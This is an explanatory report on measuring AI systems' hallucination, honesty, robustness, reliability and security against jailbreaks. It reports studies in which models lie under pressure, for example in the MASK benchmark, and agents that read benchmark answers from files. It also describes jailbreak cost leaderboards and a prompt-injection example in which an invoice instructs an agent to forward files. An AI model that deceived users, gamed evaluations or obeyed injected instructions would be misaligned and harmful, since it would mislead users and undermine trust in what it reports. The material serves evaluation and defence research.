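"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that mainstream benchmarks should penalise wrong answers, because a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh many popular tests that reward guessing. When wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing does score higher on average than abstaining. It is harder to establish that benchmark scoring makes hallucination persist, since that depends on how far developers train towards those benchmarks. Developers can reward abstention in training even when the public tests do not.

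Google's official score for SimpleQA Verified reduces the incentive to guess but doesn't remove it. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Model A gets 70% and model B gets 73%. Answering a question raises the score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the model's current score, so a model scoring 70% gains from any guess with more than a 35% chance of being right.

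### Scores that penalise wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, tests 36 models on 6,000 hard questions, without search or other tools. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule above with t set to 0.5.

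The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, which measures what a model does when it fails to give the right answer:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Model A's rate would be 100%, and model B's would be 8/38, or 21%.

In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 4.8, because it was almost as accurate and guessed less often.

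Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the benchmark, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. In its December 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a score of 67 at its maximum setting. The difference between the two figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the roughly 21% it did not get right; on the rest, it declined or gave a partly right answer. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by the tiny LFM3-1.7B at 8%.

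Readers need more than one of these numbers, because a model that declines every question has a perfect hallucination rate of zero. Its main score would also be zero, which would have ranked it fourth at launch. Jackson and colleagues found no real model close to that extreme, and the most cautious still attempted 42% of the questions. The benchmark resists gaming better, since only a tenth of the original questions are public. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by just 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that developers have trained on the public ones.

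### Honesty under pressure

None of these tests can detect when a model has the correct answer but gives a different one. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren, who also led the safetywashing study, Agarwal and colleagues, is designed to do so. The researchers first ask a model about a fact in neutral terms, several times and in some cases with related questions. If the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief. This requires only that the answers be consistent, not that the model have beliefs in the human sense.

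The test then puts the model under pressure. Its instructions might contain facts about a product but encourage it to tell the customer something different, or a user might ask it to continue a draft that contains a falsehood. An AI judge identifies the model's claim. If the claim contradicts the model's belief, it counts as a lie, whether or not the belief was true.

In March 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of the 1,500 examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of +87.3%) but to be less honest (−59.9%).

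The negative correlation may exaggerate the problem. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model also gets credit for evading the question or having no stable belief. Smaller models answer less consistently, so they have fewer stable beliefs to contradict. *The MASK Benchmark*, a post about the paper, reports that other versions of the score gave slightly weaker correlations. The researchers were confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but they were not confident that it declines.

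A reader commenting on the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #49*, a newsletter that covered the study, objected to the word "dishonesty", arguing that more capable models may just be better at playing whatever role the prompt implies. The objection is fair when the user openly asks for disinformation, since nobody in the conversation is fooled. It is weaker when the model misleads a customer, who is misled whether or not the model is playing a role. In a follow-up, the researchers asked GPT-4o outside its role whether it had lied, and its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. GPT-4o could evidently identify its statements as false, though this doesn't show that it intended to deceive.

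Later models have done much better. The top honesty scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, are about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3%, ahead of the larger Claude Opus 4 at 87.9%. Evasion and unstable beliefs still count as honest in these scores, and together they make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses across models.

Honesty has also fallen between releases. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's testing in 2026, gives honesty scores of 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic then found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, more often following instructions to assert falsehoods it judged fairly harmless. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI's coding model Grok Code Fast 1 lied in 71.9% of cases, above the company's own limit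 of 50%.

### Reasoning and invented answers

Reasoning training could make invented answers more or less common. Writing out steps helps when a model can check its own work. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek's V3 model miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the company's reasoning model R1 counted them reliably by spelling out the word. But reasoning can't supply a birthday that the model never learned. Training that rewards only right answers also encourages guessing, as the benchmarks do.

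On the FACTS grounding test, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did worse than GPT-4.1, which answers without a reasoning stage, but GPT-5, also a reasoning model, did far better than all three. The change was largest among the small models. On the FACTS questions from memory, o4-mini got 20% right, declined 11% and got 69% wrong, while GPT-5 mini got 16% right, declined 68% and got 16% wrong. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* reports a similar improvement in OpenAI's own tests on SimpleQA, where invented answers fell from about 75% for o4-mini to about 26% for GPT-5's small reasoning model.

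Progress since then has been uneven. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reported, from OpenAI's figures, that the share of responses with a major error on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations rose from 7.3% for GPT-5 to 8.8% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2, all in their reasoning versions. In September, The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The two sets of figures may come from different tests, so they do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was worse than GPT-5.2. A model can also make few mistakes in everyday conversation and still guess at nearly everything it doesn't know. GPT-5.4 had a hallucination rate of about 89% on AA-Omniscience, according to Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 Shows 50% Knowledge Accuracy but 89% Hallucination Rate*.

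These models differ in much more than reasoning, so the figures cannot isolate its effect. Scale Labs offers closer comparisons, although they measure honesty rather than how often models invent answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1% with reasoning and 72.3% without. The two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash were almost equal, and o3-mini scored slightly lower at higher reasoning effort, within the margin of error. Reasoning training has no consistent effect in these results. The early OpenAI reasoning models were unusually prone to inventing answers, but later ones show that reasoning training does not necessarily cause this.

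### What rises with capability

The results are consistent with the view that knowledge tends to rise with capability, while abstention and honesty depend on what training rewards. The link between knowledge and capability is well supported. Knowledge rose with computing power in the MASK study and with model size on AA-Omniscience, as TruthfulQA's high correlation with capability would suggest. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% in the original paper to 79% in December 2026, even though the newer version is harder. There are exceptions, such as Claude Opus 4.5, which got 31% of the FACTS trivia questions right and declined 14%. It would still have scored below the older GPT-4.1 if it had correctly answered every question it declined.

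Abstention does not follow capability. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, another tiny model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. When Claude Fable 5 came out, it was the most accurate model but ranked 15th at avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Successive models from one company can also differ widely. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on AA-Omniscience and was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. This implies a hallucination rate of about 85% for Gemini 3 Pro, while the best Gemini 4 models have a rate of 4%. The change of questions between the two versions of the benchmark is unlikely to explain a difference that large. By contrast, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, which left its net score slightly lower.

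There is less evidence that rewards cause these differences, because developers seldom publish exactly what they reward. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced its lying. In the MASK study, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues trained an older model, Llama-2-13B, to bring its internal activity closer to the pattern it showed when told to be honest, which raised its honesty by 13.1 points. Training for other goals, such as a warmer tone, can increase factual errors. But rewards do not explain everything, since Epoch nearly eliminated abstention with a few sentences of instructions and no training.

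A model can abstain more often and still answer almost as many questions correctly. On the FACTS questions that models answer from memory, GPT-5's share of right answers was about one percentage point lower than o3's, and its share of wrong answers was ten points lower. This is not a joint improvement by the strict definition, because accuracy fell, but almost anyone relying on the answers would prefer GPT-5. If developers publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, along with the instructions the model received, readers can compare models using a penalty for wrong answers that suits their own use.

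## Measuring robustness

A robust system keeps performing well across repeated runs and when its inputs or working conditions vary. A program that reads road signs should recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it. A booking assistant that completes a job on Monday should be able to complete the same job on Tuesday, even if the customer words the request differently.

The debate over whether robustness reduces capability began with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. An attacker can fool them by changing each pixel so slightly that people rarely notice. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as birds, cats and trucks, and lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports that an ordinary network classified 93.8%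 of the untouched test pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones.

The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for the small change to a picture that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the network to classify the altered picture correctly. In the same experiments, this raised accuracy under attack from zero to 43.5%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures (ordinary accuracy) fell to 83.5%.

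### A proof that the two goals can conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a dataset for which this loss is unavoidable. Every example belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has one strong feature, which matches the class 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +η for class +1 and −η for class −1, where η is a tiny positive number.

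Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each has the right sign only about 51% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign more than 99% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

An attacker might shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06. This shift is small compared with the natural spread, but it moves the centre of the average from 0.03 on the right side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, which makes the averaging classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

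No cleverer classifier can escape the problem. If the strong feature is right with probability p, any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

δ × p/(1 − p)

When p is 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary examples can get at most 19% right under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can get at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% right both on ordinary examples and under attack.

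The multiplier comes from examples that look identical. Suppose an example's strong feature points to +1 and its weak ones to −1. Without an attacker, it almost certainly belongs to class −1 and its strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. With an attacker, it may belong to class +1 and its strong feature is right, which happens 95% of the time. However much training data the classifier has, it must give both kinds the same answer, and the second kind is 19 times as common.

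Experiments on real images partly supported this theory. When Tsipras and colleagues used full training sets, adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy. With very few training examples, it increased ordinary accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits, so robustness and accuracy improved together.

### Whether real pictures fit the proof

Yang and colleagues argued that photographs differ from the invented data. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference at any one pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1. The usual CIFAR-10 attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031, while every test picture is at least 0.22 from any training picture of another class. After they set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, the distance between classes was at least three times the size of the attack in all four collections they examined.

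A perfect classifier exists whenever classes are far enough apart. If pictures from different classes are always at least 2r apart, the classifier can assign each picture to the class with the nearest member. A picture changed by r or less is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so the answer stays right. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.11, more than three times the size of the attack. The data Tsipras and colleagues invented have no such gap, because the bell curves overlap.

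The proof does not show how to train such a classifier. The classifier relies on the distance to every possible member of a class, including pictures that nobody has taken. Yang and colleagues attributed the remaining trade-off to training methods, and had some evidence from their adversarially trained network. It got 99.8% of its training pictures right, 16 points more than on the test pictures, so it had overfitted the training set.

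Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorising, improved one robust training method on photographs of house numbers. Its ordinary accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and its accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. The original method had therefore not reached the best achievable combination of accuracy and robustness. The result doesn't rule out a trade-off between the two at that limit, and an undefended network still had higher ordinary accuracy, at 96.7%.

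The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Tsipras and colleagues had already accepted that a perfect robust classifier might exist for real pictures, but thought that networks might still depend on fragile features for their last few points of accuracy. Robust training would then reduce accuracy in practice, even if nothing in the data made this necessary.

### Setting the balance with one weight

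The training method in the dropout example was TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed to make the choice explicit. They split the errors under attack into two parts. Some examples are wrong even without an attack. Others are right, but lie so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted change pushes them across. TRADES therefore minimises

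error on the untouched picture + β × (largest shift in the network's output that a permitted change can cause)

The weight β sets how much the second part counts. (The paper writes it as 1/λ.) These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Weight β | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
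| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight on robustness increases, each further gain in robustness brings a larger loss of ordinary accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 improves accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by about four. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds six points under attack and lowers ordinary accuracy by another five. On handwritten digits, an easier task, ordinary accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of weights.

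The table also shows how common attacks must be for the defence to be worthwhile. If all errors are equally harmful, going from 0.1 to 1 reduces total errors only when attackers alter more than about 19% of the pictures, and going from 1 to 5 only when they alter more than 47%. Few systems are attacked that often, so robust training of this kind makes sense mainly where an error under attack is far more harmful than an ordinary one.

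### The gap on current leaderboards

Both accuracies have risen since then. The best CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained with a weight of 6 classified 84.9% of untouched pictures and 56.4% of attacked ones correctly. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, reaches 93.6% and 75.3%, even though RobustBench's attack is usually harsher. But a trade-off remains, since the best undefended classifier had already reached 99.5% on untouched pictures by 2020.

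*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with undefended ones. Comparing them with the most accurate undefended model exaggerates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because that model usually has a different design and may have trained on more data. Between models of the same design, the average loss of ordinary accuracy was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs) and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. These figures are approximate because the undefended scores come from published work with different training recipes. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so it may miss recent progress.

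Bigger models and more data improve robustness, but slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes on up to 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. They fitted curves to the results and projected that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

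In a small trial, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures. About a tenth no longer looked like what their labels said, such as a "horse" that people did not recognise. This weakens the argument from distance, because a change much smaller than the distance between two photographs in a collection can make one of them unrecognisable.

The theorem has a similar weakness. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objected that the theorem's attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. In the invented data, an example whose weak features strongly indicate class −1 nearly always belongs to that class without an attacker, so −1 is the correct answer to give on that evidence.

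For image classifiers, much of the current tradeoff between accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack seems to come from training methods, since better methods have improved both. Some of the tradeoff shrinks with scale. The last ten points or so of accuracy under attack are lost because of the test data, and no classifier should be expected to recover them.

### Success on every run

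Research on the robustness of language-model agents is mostly about ordinary variation, while jailbreaks and prompt injection are treated as security problems. The simplest kind of variation comes from running the same agent on the same task again. If an agent succeeds in 90% of independent runs, it has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding in all of eight runs and an almost 100% chance of succeeding in at least one of them. A developer can truthfully report any of these three figures for the same agent.

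The 43% figure is based on the assumption that the agent is equally likely to fail at every task. Suppose instead that it always completes 90% of tasks and always fails the other 10%. Its average success rate is still 90%, but it now succeeds eight times out of eight on 90% of tasks. Its owner can learn which tasks not to give it, which is impossible when failures are random.

Real agents fall between these extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A run succeeded only if the agent left the company's records in the right state. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times, so its failures were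 heavily concentrated in particular tasks. Kimi-K3, whose parameters anyone can download, succeeded in 57.4% of runs, nine points below Claude Opus 5, but completed only 17.6% of tasks all 20 times, 30 points below.

Which model is better can depend on whether the user can check the work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on unfamiliar software projects, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, against 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks all five times, against nine for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude is the better choice for someone who can generate several attempts and test them, but someone who has to accept the first attempt may prefer GPT-6 Astra, even though its average per run was slightly lower.

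A published success from a single run can also be luck. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 87 tasks five times with a Claude Sonnet model. The model passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 every time.

To estimate the chance that an agent succeeds in all of eight runs, testers need many more than eight runs, or many tasks. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the standard estimate for an agent with c successes in n runs, which is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With ten runs and k at 8, ten successes give 100%, nine give 20% and eight give 2.2%. The estimate is right on average but varies widely for a single task. *AgentWorld* describes the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but for an agent with a true success rate of 80%, that chance would be 17%.

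### Whether reliability keeps up with accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made the broadest attempt to measure these properties over time. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 research questions from a benchmark called GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 customer-service requests from another, τ-bench. The overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

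- Consistency: whether five runs of a task give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost. For results, the score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1.
- Robustness: accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The researchers reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.
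- Predictability: whether the agent knows when it has succeeded. After each task it states its confidence, which the researchers grade with the Brier score, reversed so that higher is better.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily while reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on GAIA. Agents coped well with broken tools but less well with reworded requests. Their stated confidence came closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at telling their successes from their failures. A separate safety score, which covers how often and how badly agents break the rules of the job, improved in the newest models. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

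Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, maintained by the same researchers, describes the changes since their first version. The original consistency formula gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. Some agents could open a file containing the GAIA answers, or had found copies online. After fixing these problems and adding newer models, the researchers reached the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

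The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is weaker than it sounds, because the two have different scales. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy runs from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Most robustness scores are already above 0.9 and have little room to rise. An agent can also get a high consistency score by failing consistently. The least accurate agent gets 0.80 for consistent results, while one with 50% accuracy gets 0.55. A model that improves from always failing to sometimes succeeding will therefore look less reliable on this measure.

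Reliability is correlated with capability, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. In the tracker's scores, the rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is +0.88. Accuracy has a correlation of +0.90 with predictability, +0.57 with consistency and +0.50 with robustness. The high figure for predictability is unsurprising because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. These numbers are rough because they cover only 15 agents, but they suggest readers should look at the component scores before the overall score.

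Rabanser and colleagues point out that only perfect accuracy guarantees reliability, in response to the objection that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. Results from a nearly solved benchmark partly support them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that agents passed 93% of runs on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of scientific papers, and that the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. But the agents' average stated confidence was 32%, so a user who trusted it would have rechecked a lot of correct work.

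Some of the apparent unreliability comes from the test data. Earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On the full set, agents looked more overconfident because the answer key marked some correct work as wrong. Training probably explains part of the uneven progress, since developers may train for calibration more than for consistency. They don't publish enough to confirm this.

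Larger models tended to make better calibrated and more robust agents, but smaller ones were often just as consistent or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to do a task. The models also differ in ways other than size, so size may not be the cause. Operators can make a model more consistent but less varied by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever they could, and results still differed from run to run. One likely reason is small rounding differences in the calculations on busy servers.

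## Measuring security

Tests of average performance are a poor guide to security (resistance to misuse, hijacking and theft) because they measure how a system handles typical inputs. An attacker chooses the input, can try repeatedly, and needs only one unusual input that works. A safeguard that fails against 1% of attacks may therefore be nearly useless, even though a booking agent that fails on 1% of jobs is a good one.

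If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring that chance down to 1%, the developer would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about one in 10,000.

Real attempts to break a model are not independent. The testing company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 4,508 participants and 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model. If every message independently had that chance, anyone who sent 100 would succeed about 94% of the time. Participants sent more than 1,200 each on average, yet only about a quarter ever broke a model. Some may have given up after a few messages, but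 differences in skill probably explain much of the remaining gap. An average success rate combines people who rarely succeed with people who succeed often, and the second group matters more for security.

### Attack success on a fixed set

The simplest measure is to run a prepared set of attacks and count the harmful answers. The test is cheap to run, repeatable and the same for every model. In November 2026, Gray Swan put the chance that one attempt would get help with biological weapons at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

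However, developers can train models against familiar attacks, and attackers can switch to new ones. *OpenRT* (2026) reports that fixed attacks often succeeded less than 20% of the time against models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, while attacks that adapted to the model's replies could succeed more than 90% of the time, even against advanced models.

The success rate of attacks also depends on the length of the conversation. Cisco, which sells security products, compared single-message attacks with longer exchanges on 15 models. In the longer exchanges, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% against Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by 35 points against Amazon's Nova Lite. A ranking based on single messages can therefore be badly wrong for longer conversations.

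AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how much protection a model loses under attack. Testers measure the share of answers that break no safety rule, first with plain requests and then with publicly known jailbreaks applied, using the same evaluators both times. A model that scores 95% without an attack and 75% under one has a "resilience gap" of 20 points. According to MLCommons, all 39 models it tested scored lower under attack. In the text-only results, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system earned the top grade. MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so the results describe the industry as a whole and buyers can't use them to choose a system.

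Readers need the scores with and without an attack, as well as the gap between them, because a model that already complies with most direct harmful requests can show only a small gap. By contrast, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when its safeguards were attacked. A refusal test without an attacker would have made it look almost perfectly safe.

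### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how long a skilled attacker takes to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the older system. Jailbreaking the newer one required a new attack and took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

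This is good evidence that defences can improve quickly, but it covers two unnamed systems and requests about biological misuse, an area developers defend unusually well. Progress was much more limited in other subjects and for some other systems. The institute also cautions that a model's compliance doesn't show that its answers were accurate or that a novice could use them. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so the newer system was still not secure, even though it was harder to break.

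The time an expert needs to break a system can still distinguish between well-defended systems when fixed tests no longer can. This measure is hard to reproduce, though, because another expert might need two hours or twenty, and someone who has broken one model brings that experience to the next.

### The cost of finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, tried to turn the search into a repeatable procedure with a price. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them automatically. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker had put together. They first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains. If it worked on at least half of a domain's requests, they tried it on a larger sample, and if it passed that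 stage, on all 72 requests in the domain. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of those 72 requests.

The estimated cost is roughly the price of one attempt, times the number of combinations an attacker would try before finding a universal one, times the attempts needed to check each combination. These were the results in July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
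|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, not a price at which either model broke. Random search found no successes in 1,000 trials, but that would happen about 5% of the time even if three in every 1,000 combinations worked, since 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. Timm and colleagues give the same limit wherever random search found nothing, including for biology on Grok 4.5. The limit therefore depends heavily on how much they searched, and it can't be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is more secure.

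The lower prices are also less exact than they look. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the price of breaking Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity at $24. The technical report gives $206 for an attacker who screens combinations cheaply before confirming them, and $954 for one who tests each in full. Timm and colleagues found that the method changed the prices but not the ranking of the models.

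The prices all apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The tests left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, the kind *OpenRT* found most effective, and did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. The automated graders missed about 24% of the jailbreaks that people identified and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks. The announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A low price is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but a high price shows only that a known set of attacks failed.

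A jailbreak can matter even if it isn't universal. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify a few known software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US Commerce Department responded by restricting access to the model, according to the security company F5 (2026). Anthropic disagreed, calling the jailbreak narrow, but suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on July 1, after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Two weeks later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed grading each jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Such grades would help distinguish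 the Amazon finding from a jailbreak that works across a whole field.

### Whether newer releases resist attacks better

The best way to compare releases is to give both generations the same attacks. Researchers did this with 726 prompts by 26 professional red teamers, people who attack a system in order to test it. Half the prompts were text only and half combined text with images. Human raters made 82,256 judgements of how harmful the answers were. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

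| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 19% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 19% | GPT-5: 27% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus: 39% | Qwen Omni: 34% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B: 62% | Pixtral Large: 55% |

The two model families that started out safest got worse and the other two got better, but the developers' ranking did not change. In this comparison, a model's developer was a better indicator of its safety than its generation was.

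The increases for Claude and GPT need careful interpretation. Both newer models refused outright less often, so part of the change may come from efforts to make them refuse fewer harmless requests. Even mildly harmful content counted as a success, and different groups of people rated the two generations. However, the paper's main text gives lower success rates for the two older models than its table of results does, and those figures would make the deterioration larger. The tests used fixed prompts in English, with no follow-up messages. The results show that a new release can be easier to attack, but they don't establish that this is usual.

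Other comparisons also show security both improving and worsening between versions. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) found that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the versions before and after it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports a marked improvement from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, most of which disappeared in Fable 5.1. The weak points also changed, so a customer who had tested one version could not assume that the results held for the next. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that an unmodified public jailbreak for the previous model still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

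### Agents: finished tasks and resisted attacks

An AI agent that reads email or web pages faces prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in that material, such as a line in an invoice telling the agent to forward the user's files. As with refusals, the share of attacks an agent resists means little without the share of tasks it completes, because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack.

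*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well AI agents complete tasks and resist injected instructions. It has 97 tasks, such as managing email, online banking and booking travel, and 629 security tests that each combine a task with an injected instruction. The benchmark records how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attack succeeds. At launch, the best models completed less than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models also failed at the attacker's task.

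*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which changes the system around the model instead of training the model to spot attacks. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in a supplier's latest email. One model sees only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and extracts those values. Text in the email therefore cannot add a step to the program. It could still supply a false account number, so the software running the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before acting. A rule might require the user's approval for any payment to an account number taken from an email.

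With this protection, the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without it. In return, the protection offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on which attacks the testers thought of, though it does depend on how good the rules are. The design suits tasks that the agent can plan in advance, but works poorly when the agent has to read something before it can know what to do.

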